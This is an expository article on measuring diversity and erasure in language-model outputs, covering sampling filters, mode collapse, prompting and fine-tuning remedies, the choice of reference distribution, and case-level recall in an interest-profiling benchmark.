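| Football | 50% | 66.7% | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Tennis | 25% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 25.8% |
| Cricket | 15% | 0 | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Rowing | 7% | 0 | 0 | 7.2% |
| Fencing | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p keeps cricket because football and tennis together reach only 75%. Min-p sets its cut-off at 5%, a tenth of football's 50%, so it keeps rowing but drops fencing.

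Without a filter, 1,000 answers would include about 30 mentions of fencing. With any of these filters, a million answers would include none, and the rule of three would put fencing's share below 3 in a million. That bound is correct for the filtered model, but 10,000 times too low for the model without a filter.

A lower temperature can make a filter stricter. At a temperature of 0.5, the five probabilities become about 73%, 18%, 7%, 1% and 0.3%. If the software applies the temperature first, top-p at 0.8 then removes cricket as well.

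However, these filters remove individual tokens. An answer about law could begin in thousands of ways, and a filter would have to block all of them to empty the category. Truncation is therefore a more plausible explanation for a missing word or name than for a missing topic. Long words are especially likely to go missing because a model often writes them as several tokens, each of which has to pass the filter.

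### The Word Coverage Score

Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, measured how often filters block words that human authors used. They randomly chose 100 fairly uncommon words, such as "crimson" and "parcels", ranked between 10,000 and 40,000 by frequency on the web. For each word they found ten passages in books published before 1919, which gave 1,000 cases.

In their forced-path audit, they gave a model the 256 tokens before the word and checked whether the word's first token would pass the filter. They then added that token to the text, even if it had failed, and checked the next one. The word counted as reachable in a passage only if all its tokens passed. The Word Coverage Score is the share of the 1,000 cases in which the word was reachable.

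The study covered seven pairs of open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a further-trained version of it, usually an instruct model. The table gives the results for six models at or near their recommended settings. A word counts as "erased" if it was unreachable in all ten passages. The last column shows how many words would be erased if every word were equally reachable and the passages were independent.

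| Model | Word Coverage Score | Words erased | Erased if all words were equally reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.230 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B (base) | 0.173 | 22% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.160 | 37% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.144 | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.124 | 48% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it (instruction-tuned) | 0.059 | 57% | 54% |

The filters clearly block many of the authors' choices, but "erased" is too strong, because a word that is unreachable in all ten passages may be reachable in an eleventh. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, 57% of words are unreachable in all ten, close to the 54% expected if all words were equally reachable. If they were, using 50 passages per word would reduce the figure to about 5%. For Llama, the observed figure is over four times the one expected on that assumption, so some words must be consistently harder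 to reach than others.

The score also doesn't measure how much the filter matters in practice. If a blocked word had a probability of one in a million, the model would almost never produce it even without the filter. And several words may suit the same passage, so a model that can't produce the author's word may still have good alternatives.

Across all matched settings, instruction tuning changed the mean score only slightly, from 0.290 for the base models to 0.277 for the tuned ones. The score fell substantially for Gemma 4 but improved for Gemma 3. Awad and colleagues could not test closed models, because the method needs the full list of token probabilities at each step.

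### Comparing OLMo with its training data

Comparing the same model with and without a filter can show how much of a gap truncation explains. Wu and Farnia (2026) did this in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* for OLMo, whose training data are public. They took 20,000 short openings from the data, had the model continue each by a few tokens, and compared its continuations with those in the data.

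One of the checks counted exact matches for 192 countries, 80 sports and 118 occupations. Ancestral sampling draws from the model's unfiltered probabilities, nucleus sampling is top-p, and greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Each cell gives the number of different terms found, followed by the effective number based on entropy.

| Source of continuations | Countries (192) | Sports (80) | Occupations (118) |
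|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95 / 54.4 | 35 / 22.4 | 75 / 49.9 |
| Ancestral | 83 / 41.9 | 24 / 18.4 | 68 / 44.7 |
| Nucleus | 82 / 37.3 | 25 / 17.9 | 69 / 42.6 |
| Greedy | 82 / 26.9 | 20 / 13.6 | 66 / 35.9 |

Truncation had almost no effect on coverage here. Nucleus sampling produced one fewer country than ancestral sampling, but one more sport and one more occupation. It made the mentions more concentrated, since the effective number was lower on all three lists. Most of the coverage gap between the model and its training data was present without truncation.

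The greedy results show that output can be concentrated in a few categories without covering fewer overall. Greedy decoding mentioned as many countries as nucleus sampling, because the 20,000 openings differed, but the UK and the United States each received about 20% of its country mentions, compared with 8.4% and 4.3% in the training data.

Even the human-written continuations did not mention 97 of the 192 countries. A few tokens after each of 20,000 openings are too little text to mention every country, so an auditor who measured coverage against the full list would have found a large gap in the training data itself. The comparison also fixes the number of continuations, not the number of country mentions. Without rarefaction, part of the coverage gap between OLMo and the human text could come from OLMo mentioning countries less often.

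A larger model did not remove the gap. Wu and Farnia estimated the effective number of different continuations from how similar their meanings were. For OLMo-3-7B, this number was 12% lower than for the training data with ancestral sampling, 16% lower with nucleus sampling and 33% lower with greedy decoding. Raising the original model's temperature to about 1.9 made its continuations as varied as the training data, but more of them then fell outside the range of the real continuations.

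### Mode collapse

When many answers are equally good, a model trained to follow instructions often repeats one or a few of them. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value. It is a leading reason why models leave out answers they can produce.

Jang and colleagues tested the versions of OLMo-2 that its developers released from each stage of training. They told each version to answer in stated proportions and measured the total variation distance between those proportions and its answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferences between responses, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More training does not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training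 on code scored 0.17, slightly better than its base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54.

One proposed cause is that people who rate responses prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the response that a base model considered more probable more helpful. In the standard theory of training on such ratings, if the answers are equally good, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to:

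(base model's probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

α is the weight that raters give to typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours already common answers. With γ = 3, the five sports in the earlier example would go from 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3% to about 87%, 11%, 2%, 0.2% and 0.02%. Without truncation, a sample of 1,000 answers would then miss fencing 83% of the time. Top-p at 0.8 would leave only football, so training and truncation can together empty a category that neither would empty alone.

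Preference for typical text can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of the Tulu 3 model to continue poems. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example responses, and then to 10.8% after preference training. Most of the loss therefore came before raters' preferences could have had a direct effect.

Reinforcement learning can narrow the answers in another way. If every correct solution earns the same reward, the one a model produces most often receives the most reinforcement and becomes even more common. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with three methods on five kinds of problem that have many correct solutions. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, two correct answers became less likely to differ.

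The same study shows that large samples do not necessarily solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered each test problem 512 times. The Python problems had several hundred known solutions on average, but the model found one to four of them, less than 2%. Mixing the answers of two models covered more solutions than either model alone, because different models settle on different answers. Raising the temperature also revealed more solutions but sometimes reduced accuracy. The models could therefore produce at least some of the missing solutions.

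### What a different prompt recovers

Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method that asks a model for several answers and their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 known correct answers. They collected 100 answers per question for every method. The direct method used 100 separate requests, while the list and Verbalized Sampling methods asked for 20 answers at a time. The table shows averages for eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

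| Method | Share of known answers found | Share of responses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 10% | 100% |
| Plain list | 64% | 96% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 67% | 96% |
| Verbalized Sampling over several turns | 71% | 96% |

The models were clearly able to produce most of the answers that they had failed to give one at a time. The prompts didn't contain the answers, the models' weights did not change, and guessing cannot explain the improvement because 96% of the responses were correct.

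Nearly all the gain came from asking for a list, and stating the probabilities added only three percentage points. This is expected because a single list of 20 different states covers 40% of the 50 states, while a model that receives separate requests can answer "California" every time. The stated probabilities are useful in another way, since those Claude 4 Sonnet gave for all the states closely matched how often each state's name occurred in a large collection of web text.

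The models may have known some of the answers that remained missing. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked for as many valid answers as possible to 23 other questions with fixed answer sets. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 96.9% coverage with up to 50 answers per question. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but the result is a reason not to treat 71% as the limit of a model's knowledge.

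A model can also describe a range of answers more accurately than it produces one. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion survey questions as 100 different people. The total variation distance between its answers and the real ones was 0.46. When they asked the model to estimate the percentages directly, the distance fell to 0.22. Changing the wording and the order of the options from one simulated person to the next reduced the original error by only 21%.

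Recovering the missing answers through prompting shows that the model could produce them, but the original gap can still cause problems. Someone who asks for one state still gets California, and a developer who uses the original prompt to generate training data still gets very little about Wyoming. The coverage figure for that prompt was correct as a measure of the model's default behaviour, but it didn't measure how much the model knows.

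### What fine-tuning recovers

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more varied, but this is weaker evidence about what the model knew beforehand. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. They measured how often two of a model's answers to the same question match, then divided that rate by the rate for people in the same demographic group. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices (measured by the order-2 effective number) as people do.

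Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer answers could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started close to that level, but on one survey its ratio rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered.

Low diversity isn't universal either. In a second experiment, on computer programs, both Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level.

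Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two matching probabilities cannot differ by more than the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. If the divergence is 0.01, the matching probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that learns the human distribution closely enough must therefore also learn its diversity.

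A ratio of 1 does not show that a model gives each answer as often as people do. If 70% of people answer yes and 30% no, two random answers match 58% of the time, and the same is true of a model that answers no 70% of the time and yes 30%. Rare answers also barely affect the ratio, as with any order-2 measure, so it could be very close to 1 for a model that never gives an answer that 1% of people give.

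The training examples came from the population that the models were supposed to match, so fine-tuning may have taught the models answers they had not learned before. The results show that small models can learn a human level of diversity, so low diversity isn't a fixed limit of the technology. They don't show whether a particular missing answer was absent from the model or only suppressed. An auditor could test that by leaving all examples of one category out of the fine-tuning data. If the model then gave correct answers in that category, it must have learned about the category before fine-tuning, although a lack of correct answers would not prove that it hadn't.

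## What should a model's category frequencies be compared with?

Neither coverage nor the Gini coefficient accounts for how often a category should appear. An even split gets the best score on both but is rarely the right target. Suppose a farm vet's real cases are 80% cattle, 10% sheep and 10% horses, and three models each write 1,000 practice cases for trainees.

| | Cattle | Sheep | Horses | Coverage | Gini |
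|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet's real cases | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Model P | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Model Q | 50% | 49% | 1% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Model R | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.00 |

Model P reproduces the vet's caseload exactly, yet it has the highest Gini coefficient of the three models. The maximum for three categories is only 0.67. Model Q gives horses a tenth of their proper share but has full coverage and a lower Gini coefficient than P. Model R has the best possible score on both measures, but its trainees would think that horses are as common as cattle.

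To detect the shortage of horses, an auditor has to compare the outputs with a reference distribution, which here is obviously the vet's own caseload. The right reference is usually less obvious for countries, cultures or opinions, and the choice can reverse the conclusion about a model.

### The erasure set and the erasure measure

The factor-of-three rule from the first section, which Schwöbel and colleagues applied to countries, works with any reference and any factor *r*. The erasure set contains every category for which:

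reference share ÷ model's share > r

With *r* = 3, Model Q's erasure set contains only horses, whose ratio is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Cattle have a ratio of 1.6. Model R's erasure set is empty, because its highest ratio is 2.4, for cattle.

The size of the set shows how many categories fall short, but not by how much. The erasure measure adds up the logarithms of the ratios, weighting each by the category's reference share:

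ER = Σ (reference share) × ln(reference share ÷ model's share)

The sum runs over the erasure set only. For Model Q it is 0.10 × ln 10, or 0.23, and for P and R it is zero.

Summing over all the categories would give the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For Model Q, cattle contribute 0.376, sheep −0.159 and horses 0.230, for a total of 0.447. Model R scores slightly worse, at 0.460, because its moderate shortage of cattle affects a very large category. The erasure measure excludes moderate shortages and isolates the severe one.

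Schwöbel and colleagues preferred log-ratios to the total variation distance, which depends on differences in percentage points and so barely changes when a small country is missing. The weights partly undo the advantage of log-ratios by making a shortage count for more when it affects more people.

The choice of *r* has a weaker justification. They picked 3 because, for every model they tested, it was the whole number that brought the erasure measure closest to the full divergence. At that value, the terms outside the erasure set roughly cancelled out, which is mathematically convenient but is no reason to think that harm begins at a threefold shortage. They also mention a US hiring guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as substantially different. Using that threshold would make *r* 1.25 and flag many more countries.

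Pakistan, mentioned in the first section, illustrates these definitions. GPT-2 favors Canada over Pakistan nine to one, but Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers, so Pakistan's ratio is about 36 times Canada's. Pakistan would therefore be in the erasure set unless GPT-2 gave Canada at least about 12 times its proper share. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Canada has 2% of the English speakers and Pakistan 8%, and that the model gives Canada 4.5% and Pakistan 0.5%. Pakistan's ratio is then 8/0.5, or 16, and it adds 0.08 × ln 16, or 0.22, to the erasure measure. A country with the same ratio but 0.1% of the speakers would add only 0.003.

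These calculations use the model's own probabilities, which are never exactly zero. An auditor who works from counted outputs has a problem with empty categories, because dividing by zero makes the ratio infinite however small the sample. For a category chosen in advance, the rule of three gives a usable substitute. It puts the model's share below 3/n, so the ratio is probably at least:

(reference share) × n ÷ 3

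For law in the ten-topic example, this limit is 0.04 × 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 13, so law belongs in the erasure set at *r* = 3. For a topic with a reference share of 0.1%, the limit is 0.33, which is no evidence of a shortage. An empty category shows a threefold shortage only if the sample has at least 9 ÷ (reference share) outputs, which is 225 for law and 9,000 for the rarer topic.

### Ten early models and 127 countries

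Schwöbel and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 or earlier: four sizes of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, and two sizes of OpenLLaMA. The largest had 20 billion parameters. All were base models, so the results don't describe current assistants.

The 127 countries were those for which a Wikipedia list gave the number of English speakers. The researchers calculated each country's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its name, adding the probabilities of alternative names such as "UK" and "United Kingdom", and rescaling the results to total 100%. They had ChatGPT rephrase "I am from" and kept 16 wordings, such as "I grew up in" and "My home country is". They then varied the subject of the sentence, for instance to "my niece", which brought the total to 955 prompts.

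Every prompt wording produced some erasure, though the amount varied. The counts in the first section (22 countries erased by at least one model and five by all ten) combine results across the prompts. Larger models did about as badly as smaller ones.

The agreement between models suggests a common cause, most likely their training text. Schwöbel and colleagues counted how often each country's name appears in the Pile, the collection of text used to train GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX had an erasure score of 0.46 when compared with English-speaking populations, but only 0.08 when compared with the country mentions in the Pile. The Pile itself scored 0.46 against the populations. The model therefore matched the emphasis of its training text fairly closely, and most of the shortage was already in that text. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they did not retrain a model on rebalanced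 text to test whether the training text was the cause.

The same outputs from GPT-NeoX can therefore look faithful or badly skewed, depending on the reference. The Pile may be a reasonable reference for checking whether training worked, but not for judging whether the model represents English speakers fairly, because anything the Pile's writers left out would not count as missing from the model's outputs.

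The choice of reference matters even more if a developer trains a model to match it. Schwöbel and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 to reduce the erasure measure. Its score on the training prompts fell from 0.57 to 0.005, while its ability to predict ordinary text got about 5% worse. Training it to match the whole distribution, rather than only to correct severe shortages, made prediction almost 20% worse. Adjusting the temperature barely helped. Fine-tuning can evidently make a small model match a reference with a modest loss in predictive ability, and it would work equally well with a bad reference.

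The reference also had limitations. The counts of English speakers include second-language speakers, often rely on self-reports, and apply different standards of proficiency. Some countries, mainly in central Africa, had no figure, so they could not enter the erasure set however rarely the models mentioned them.

### An even split between cultures

More recently, in *DiSCo* (September 2026), Arora, Saraogi and colleagues asked six models 304 everyday questions about food, family and leisure, such as what people usually have for breakfast. Each question had four possible answers, each typical of a different culture. For breakfast, these were eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom). The models had to choose one answer without seeing the culture labels. The questions covered 12 cultures in all, and the researchers adjusted the results for how often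 each culture's answers appeared as options.

The study's explicit reference is an even split, in which each of the twelve cultures should receive 8.3% of the selections. On average, the UK received 18.2% and the US 17.0%, about 35% between them, while Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria received 3.0% each. The Gini coefficient ranged from 0.33 for Gemma 3n E4B to 0.40 for DeepSeek V3.2, with LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 8B in between. Coverage would not reveal this imbalance, because every culture received some selections when the six models are taken together.

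An even split is easier to defend here than for a vet's caseload, because each question offers four answers that are all correct somewhere. But it still depends on the list of cultures. Indonesia and West Java both appear, although West Java is a province of Indonesia, while India appears only through the state of Assam. Arora and colleagues chose these 12 because they were the smallest set that covered all 304 questions, a criterion unrelated to how much attention each culture deserves.

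The table compares some of their results with a second reference, each culture's share of the combined population. These shares are rough estimates. A ratio above 1 means that the models selected the culture more often than the reference implies.

| Culture | Models' share | Ratio to an even split | Approximate population share | Ratio to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 18.2% | 2.2 | 2.7% | 7 |
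| US | 17.0% | 2.0 | 13% | 1.3 |
| China | 9.8% | 1.2 | 55% | 0.2 |
| Greece | 7.1% | 0.9 | 0.4% | 18 |
| Ethiopia | 3.0% | 0.4 | 5% | 0.6 |

Switching the reference from an even split to population moves China from slightly over-represented to the most under-represented culture on the list, and Greece from slightly under-represented to the most over-represented. With *r* = 3, an even split would put no culture in the erasure set, because the most under-represented cultures, Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria, fall short by a factor of only 2.8. The population reference would put only China there. The finding that the models favour the UK holds in both comparisons.

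Some of the preference also has a less worrying explanation. *DiSCo* credits each answer to a single culture, but many people outside the US eat eggs for breakfast, and many outside the UK eat toast. A model that picked the answer true of the most people worldwide would therefore often seem to prefer American or British culture.

The evidence of a fault is stronger when the prompt says where the user lives, because the best answer then depends on the user's culture and nobody has to decide how to divide attention between cultures. The models chose that culture's answer between 43% and 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. When the prompt added that the user wanted something locally appropriate, this rose to between 50% and 66%, but for Northern Nigeria the models still chose another culture's answer 59% of the time.

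### Equal countries or equal speakers?

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tests 32 models on questions that don't name a country but whose answers differ by country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" It has 44 questions in 12 languages, with correct answers for 49 locales (pairs of a country and a language).

When asked in a language other than English, the models gave the American answer 50% of the time on average. The researchers compared this with 26%, which is how often the American answer is also correct for a country where people speak that language. For example, the researchers list 21 as the legal drinking age in both Indonesia and the US. The excess over the reference rate ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

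In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a model answered a question in French about "the constitution" with the date of the US Constitution. In another 17.5%, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. Whether the addition is a fault depends on what the user needed. Listing answers for several countries makes sense when the model doesn't know where the user lives, but that doesn't explain why the US is so often among them. Instruction-tuned models listed more answers than their base versions and had a stronger American bias, but a weaker bias toward particular countries within a language.

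For those comparisons within a language, Mor-Lan and colleagues used a reference that weights each country equally and adjusts for answers that several countries share. Compared with this reference, the models over-represented Spain, Mexico and Argentina in Spanish and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. The researchers conclude that the models favour populous countries and effectively erase smaller ones.

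However, their own analysis suggests that a population reference would give the opposite result. Representation rose with the logarithm of the number of speakers, which explained 41% of the variation between countries. A model in which it rose in proportion to the number of speakers explained only 14%. On the logarithmic fit, a country with ten times as many speakers scored just 0.19 higher, where 1 is the expected score. If a small country scored 0.90, one with ten times as many speakers would score about 1.09. If the two had equal expected shares, the larger country would appear only 21% more often, so the smaller one would appear about eight times as often per speaker.

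Both calculations are valid, but for different tasks. Treating countries equally makes sense when each country's answer is a separate fact that its residents need. For example, a Bolivian who asks for the emergency number and gets Mexico's has good reason to complain. But if the model were inventing a hundred Spanish speakers for a survey, it would be strange to include as many from Bolivia as from Mexico, because Mexico has far more of them.

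### The judgement in each reference

Suppose a group makes up 1% of a population and 0.2% of the mentions in the training text, and the auditor's list divides the population into 20 groups. The group's proper share of the outputs could be any of the following.

| Reference | Target for the group | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5% | Every group on the list deserves equal attention |
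| Population | 1% | Every person deserves equal attention |
| Training text | 0.2% | A model should keep the emphasis of what people have written |
| Human answers | However often the respondents mention it | These respondents are the right people to imitate |
| Expert judgement | Perhaps a minimum that ignores its size | Some omissions do more harm than others |

A model that mentions the group in 0.5% of its outputs would mention it a tenth as often as the first reference, half as often as the second, and more often than the third.

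The right real-world count depends on the subject, and population is only one option. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) adapted the erasure set to the captions in a dataset used to train image generators. They built a separate reference for each of eight subjects, including houses, hotels, beaches and mountains, from sources such as United Nations statistics. With *r* = 1.5, the captions under-represented 34% of countries on average and over-represented 32%. The share of under-represented countries ranged from 5% for islands to 56% for mountains. A single population reference would have hidden these differences. It would also have set an expected share of beach pictures for landlocked countries, where an empty category is usually not a fault. These figures exclude the captions that did not indicate a place, which were about 55% of the dataset.

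**Human answers** make official statistics unnecessary, but the auditor has to decide whose answers to use. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) calculates a separate reference for each social group from that group's survey answers. Suppose one group makes up 90% of a population and another makes up 10%, and 2% of the large group and 50% of the small group say they don't trust vaccines at all. The overall figure is 6.8%. A model that always gave that answer 6.8% of the time would match the population but misrepresent the small group when asked for that group's views.

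How the model's frequencies are measured also matters. One method in the same paper is to ask the model the same question five times. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time would be missing from all five attempts 59% of the time, making its category look empty. Another method is to ask for the percentages directly. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) does this by telling models to base the percentages on how humans may respond. The two methods can give different results for the same model because a model can describe opinions more accurately than it reproduces them, as the GPT-4o survey experiment in the last section showed.

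People also have blind spots. If respondents rarely think of fencing when asked to name a sport, comparing a model with them won't reveal a blind spot when the model rarely mentions it either. That is fine if the model is meant to simulate a survey. Human answers are a less suitable reference if the model is writing a reference work, or if its reviews are compared with those of human reviewers who may have missed the same flaws.

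**Expert judgement** can set a target that counting would not produce. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) proposes that measures of erasure should look for missing groups in the light of historical inequality, and should "set aside quantitative majorities and ensure qualitative 'coverage' instead". On this view, a small group should be present whatever its share of the population, because of what its absence would mean. This reference suits a coverage audit best because it is based on whether groups are present, not on their proportions. But experts disagree, and an auditor who chooses the experts can largely choose the result.

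A minimum frequency can also be stricter than it looks. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) collected 280 answers to requests such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and sorted the cities into 22 world regions. Eight regions, including Central, Western and Eastern Africa, never appeared. Eight more appeared in at most 10% of answers, which the paper calls minimal representation. But the average answer mentioned cities in about 2.4 regions, so an even split would put each region in only about 11% of answers. Requiring every region to appear in more than 10% of answers would therefore require the model to mention Micronesia almost as often as Western Europe. Requiring each region to appear at least once in 280 answers would be much less strict, and the model failed even that for eight regions.

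### What counts as erasure?

Researchers disagree about whether a low count is enough to show erasure. Qadri and colleagues define erasure as either omission, where a culture doesn't appear, or simplification, where it appears only in a one-dimensional form. In the travel answers they studied, Southern Asia came up mainly when the user was interested in spirituality. Northern Europe appeared in 28% of answers, but London was the only city the model suggested there. Comparing regions with a reference distribution would catch omission but miss simplification, unless the auditor also divided each region into cities or themes.

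Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers that define or measure erasure in language technology, and found that few of them state clearly what a better output would be. Their own definition requires an auditor to specify six things:

- who or what the system erases
- where the auditor looks for the erasure, such as in generated text
- the social or historical pattern that the system should not repeat
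- the knowledge that the output ought to reflect
- a better alternative that repeats the pattern less
- how the output plays the subject down in comparison with that alternative

A reference distribution is one way to specify what a model's category frequencies are compared with, but it doesn't establish the pattern that would make a shortage in any category harmful.

Liu and colleagues criticize the 2023 study of countries on this basis. They could not find a precise statement of the pattern that Schwöbel and colleagues wanted models to avoid, and without one they see no clear reason for the model's probabilities to match numbers of English speakers. The probabilities could also be compared with where the model's users live. Liu and colleagues also question whether probabilities are the right thing to examine, and whether the study measures the erasure of countries or of the English speakers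 in them.

The criticism is fair about the word "erasure" but weaker against the measurement, because the gaps are real and the study states what it compared the models with. The users' countries aren't a neutral alternative either. If a model serves people in Uganda badly, fewer of them will use it, and Uganda's absence would then count as correct under a reference based on users. The English-speaking population is a better reference in this respect, because the model's failures can't change it.

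Liu and colleagues also point out that some erasure is visible in a single output. If an article reports that police officers shot and killed a man, a summary that says he "died in an officer-involved shooting" hides who shot him. In another of their examples, Claude and ChatGPT were each asked to list three female researchers in deep learning, and both included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. An auditor can spot this error without knowing what share of deep-learning researchers are women.

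## Can a model cover every category and still miss what matters in a single case?

A model can cover every category overall while leaving out most of what belongs in each answer. Suppose that 100 users each have four interests from a list of 20, and that each interest belongs to 20 users. A model names one correct interest per user, and names each of the 20 interests five times overall. Its coverage is 100%, its Gini coefficient is 0, and its category proportions match the users' exactly. But it has found only one of each user's four interests.

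Case-level recall detects this problem by measuring the share of an input's correct categories that the model gives. In the example, recall is 25% for every user. A second model that found every interest except opera would have a lower coverage of 95%, but its average recall would also be 95%. An auditor who looked only at coverage would choose the first model.

The measures in the earlier sections use only the total for each category, so they would stay the same if someone shuffled the model's answers among the users. An opera lover might then get the answer meant for an angler. In the example, a shuffled answer would be right for one user in five, and average recall would drop from 25% to 5%.

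Adding more users makes coverage even less informative about individual cases. If 100 users share an interest and the model has only a 5% chance of finding it for each of them, it has a 99.4% chance of covering the category. A large audit can therefore show full coverage for a model that misses 19 out of 20 interests.

### Precision and recall in the interest audit

*GISTBench* reports something like this. DeepSeek-R1 covered 98.5% of the taxonomy but had a median recall of only 43.9% on the synthetic dataset.

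To measure recall, Fostiropoulos and colleagues first had to decide which interests each user really had. They gave a model the user's history in batches of up to 100 interactions and asked it to name interests and cite the videos that supported each one. A second model discarded irrelevant citations. Under the rules stated in the prompt, an interest counted as verified if the remaining videos included at least two deliberate positive actions (such as likes or shares), three long watches, or one deliberate action and two long watches, without too many skips.

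In one example, a model cited four videos for the interest "NBA Basketball Highlights". The user had liked one, shared one and watched two at length, so the interest passed. For "Italian Cooking Recipes", the model cited two videos that the user had watched and two that the user had skipped. This interest failed, although one more watched video would have been enough for it to pass.

The researchers then sorted the interests into the 325 categories. For each category that a model named for a user, they calculated the share of its interests that passed. They call the reference list for each user the oracle. It contains every category in which at least one of the tested models had a verified interest for that user. The two scores are:

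precision = (sum of the shares) ÷ (number of categories the model named)

recall = (sum of the shares) ÷ (number of categories in the oracle)

Suppose a user's oracle has eight categories and a model names five. In three of them all the interests pass, in one only half pass, and in the last none do. The pass rates sum to 3.5, so precision is 3.5/5, or 70%, and recall is 3.5/8, or 44%. Counting the categories with a verified interest would give a recall of 50%, so the benchmark's version is slightly stricter than case-level recall as defined above.

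It follows from the two formulas that:

recall = precision × (categories named ÷ categories in the oracle)

Recall can therefore be low because a model names too few categories or because it names them without enough evidence. The table gives the results for the synthetic dataset. Its last column is recall divided by precision, which is approximate because the published scores are medians over users.

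| Model | Precision | Recall | Categories named, relative to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 60.5% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.5% | 79% |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.0% | 49.1% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57.5% | 45.3% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 43.9% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.6% | 38.4% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 34.8% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.6% | 34.3% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 54.9% | 28.8% | 52% |
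| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 12.9% | 62% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.9% | 9.4% | 33% |

Claude 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 have similar recall for opposite reasons. DeepSeek-R1 named only about half as many categories as the oracle contained, but most of the interests it named passed, whereas Claude named almost as many categories as the oracle but only half of its claims passed. To improve, DeepSeek-R1 would mainly have to name more interests, while Claude would have to support its claims better or stop making false ones.

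Precision doesn't show whether an interest failed because the user doesn't have it or because the model cited too few of the right videos. For every model, at least 92% of the failed interests had fewer than two deliberate positive actions behind them, while only 1% to 23% had too many negative signals. Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that the models are bad at counting and attributing evidence.

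They also call coverage the main bottleneck, by which they mean recall for individual users. The eight open-weight models filled nearly the same share of the taxonomy, but their median recall ranged from 9.4% to 60.5%. Llama-3.1-8B filled three more categories than DeepSeek-R1 but had less than a third of its recall. A category counted as filled even if the interest listed in it had no supporting evidence, so a model could improve its taxonomy coverage by guessing.

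Precision was higher than recall for all eleven models, which suggests that coverage is the bottleneck, but this is partly a result of how the researchers built the oracle. Precision is higher than recall whenever a model names fewer categories than the oracle contains, and a list that pools eleven models will usually be longer than any one model's list. For Claude, weak or false claims seem at least as important as missing ones. The case for coverage as the bottleneck is much stronger for DeepSeek-R1. On KuaiRec, a public dataset of short-video viewing, its precision was even higher, at 89.8%, and its recall was only 29.5%.

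### What a reference made from models can't detect

A recall score based on this kind of oracle depends on which other models took part. On the synthetic dataset, GPT-OSS-120B had a recall of 60.5% when the oracle pooled all the models. In a separate experiment on history length, the same model scored 91.0% with the same batch size and almost the same precision. The most likely explanation is that the second oracle pooled only that model's own runs. Fostiropoulos and colleagues warn against comparing recall between evaluations that used different sets of models.

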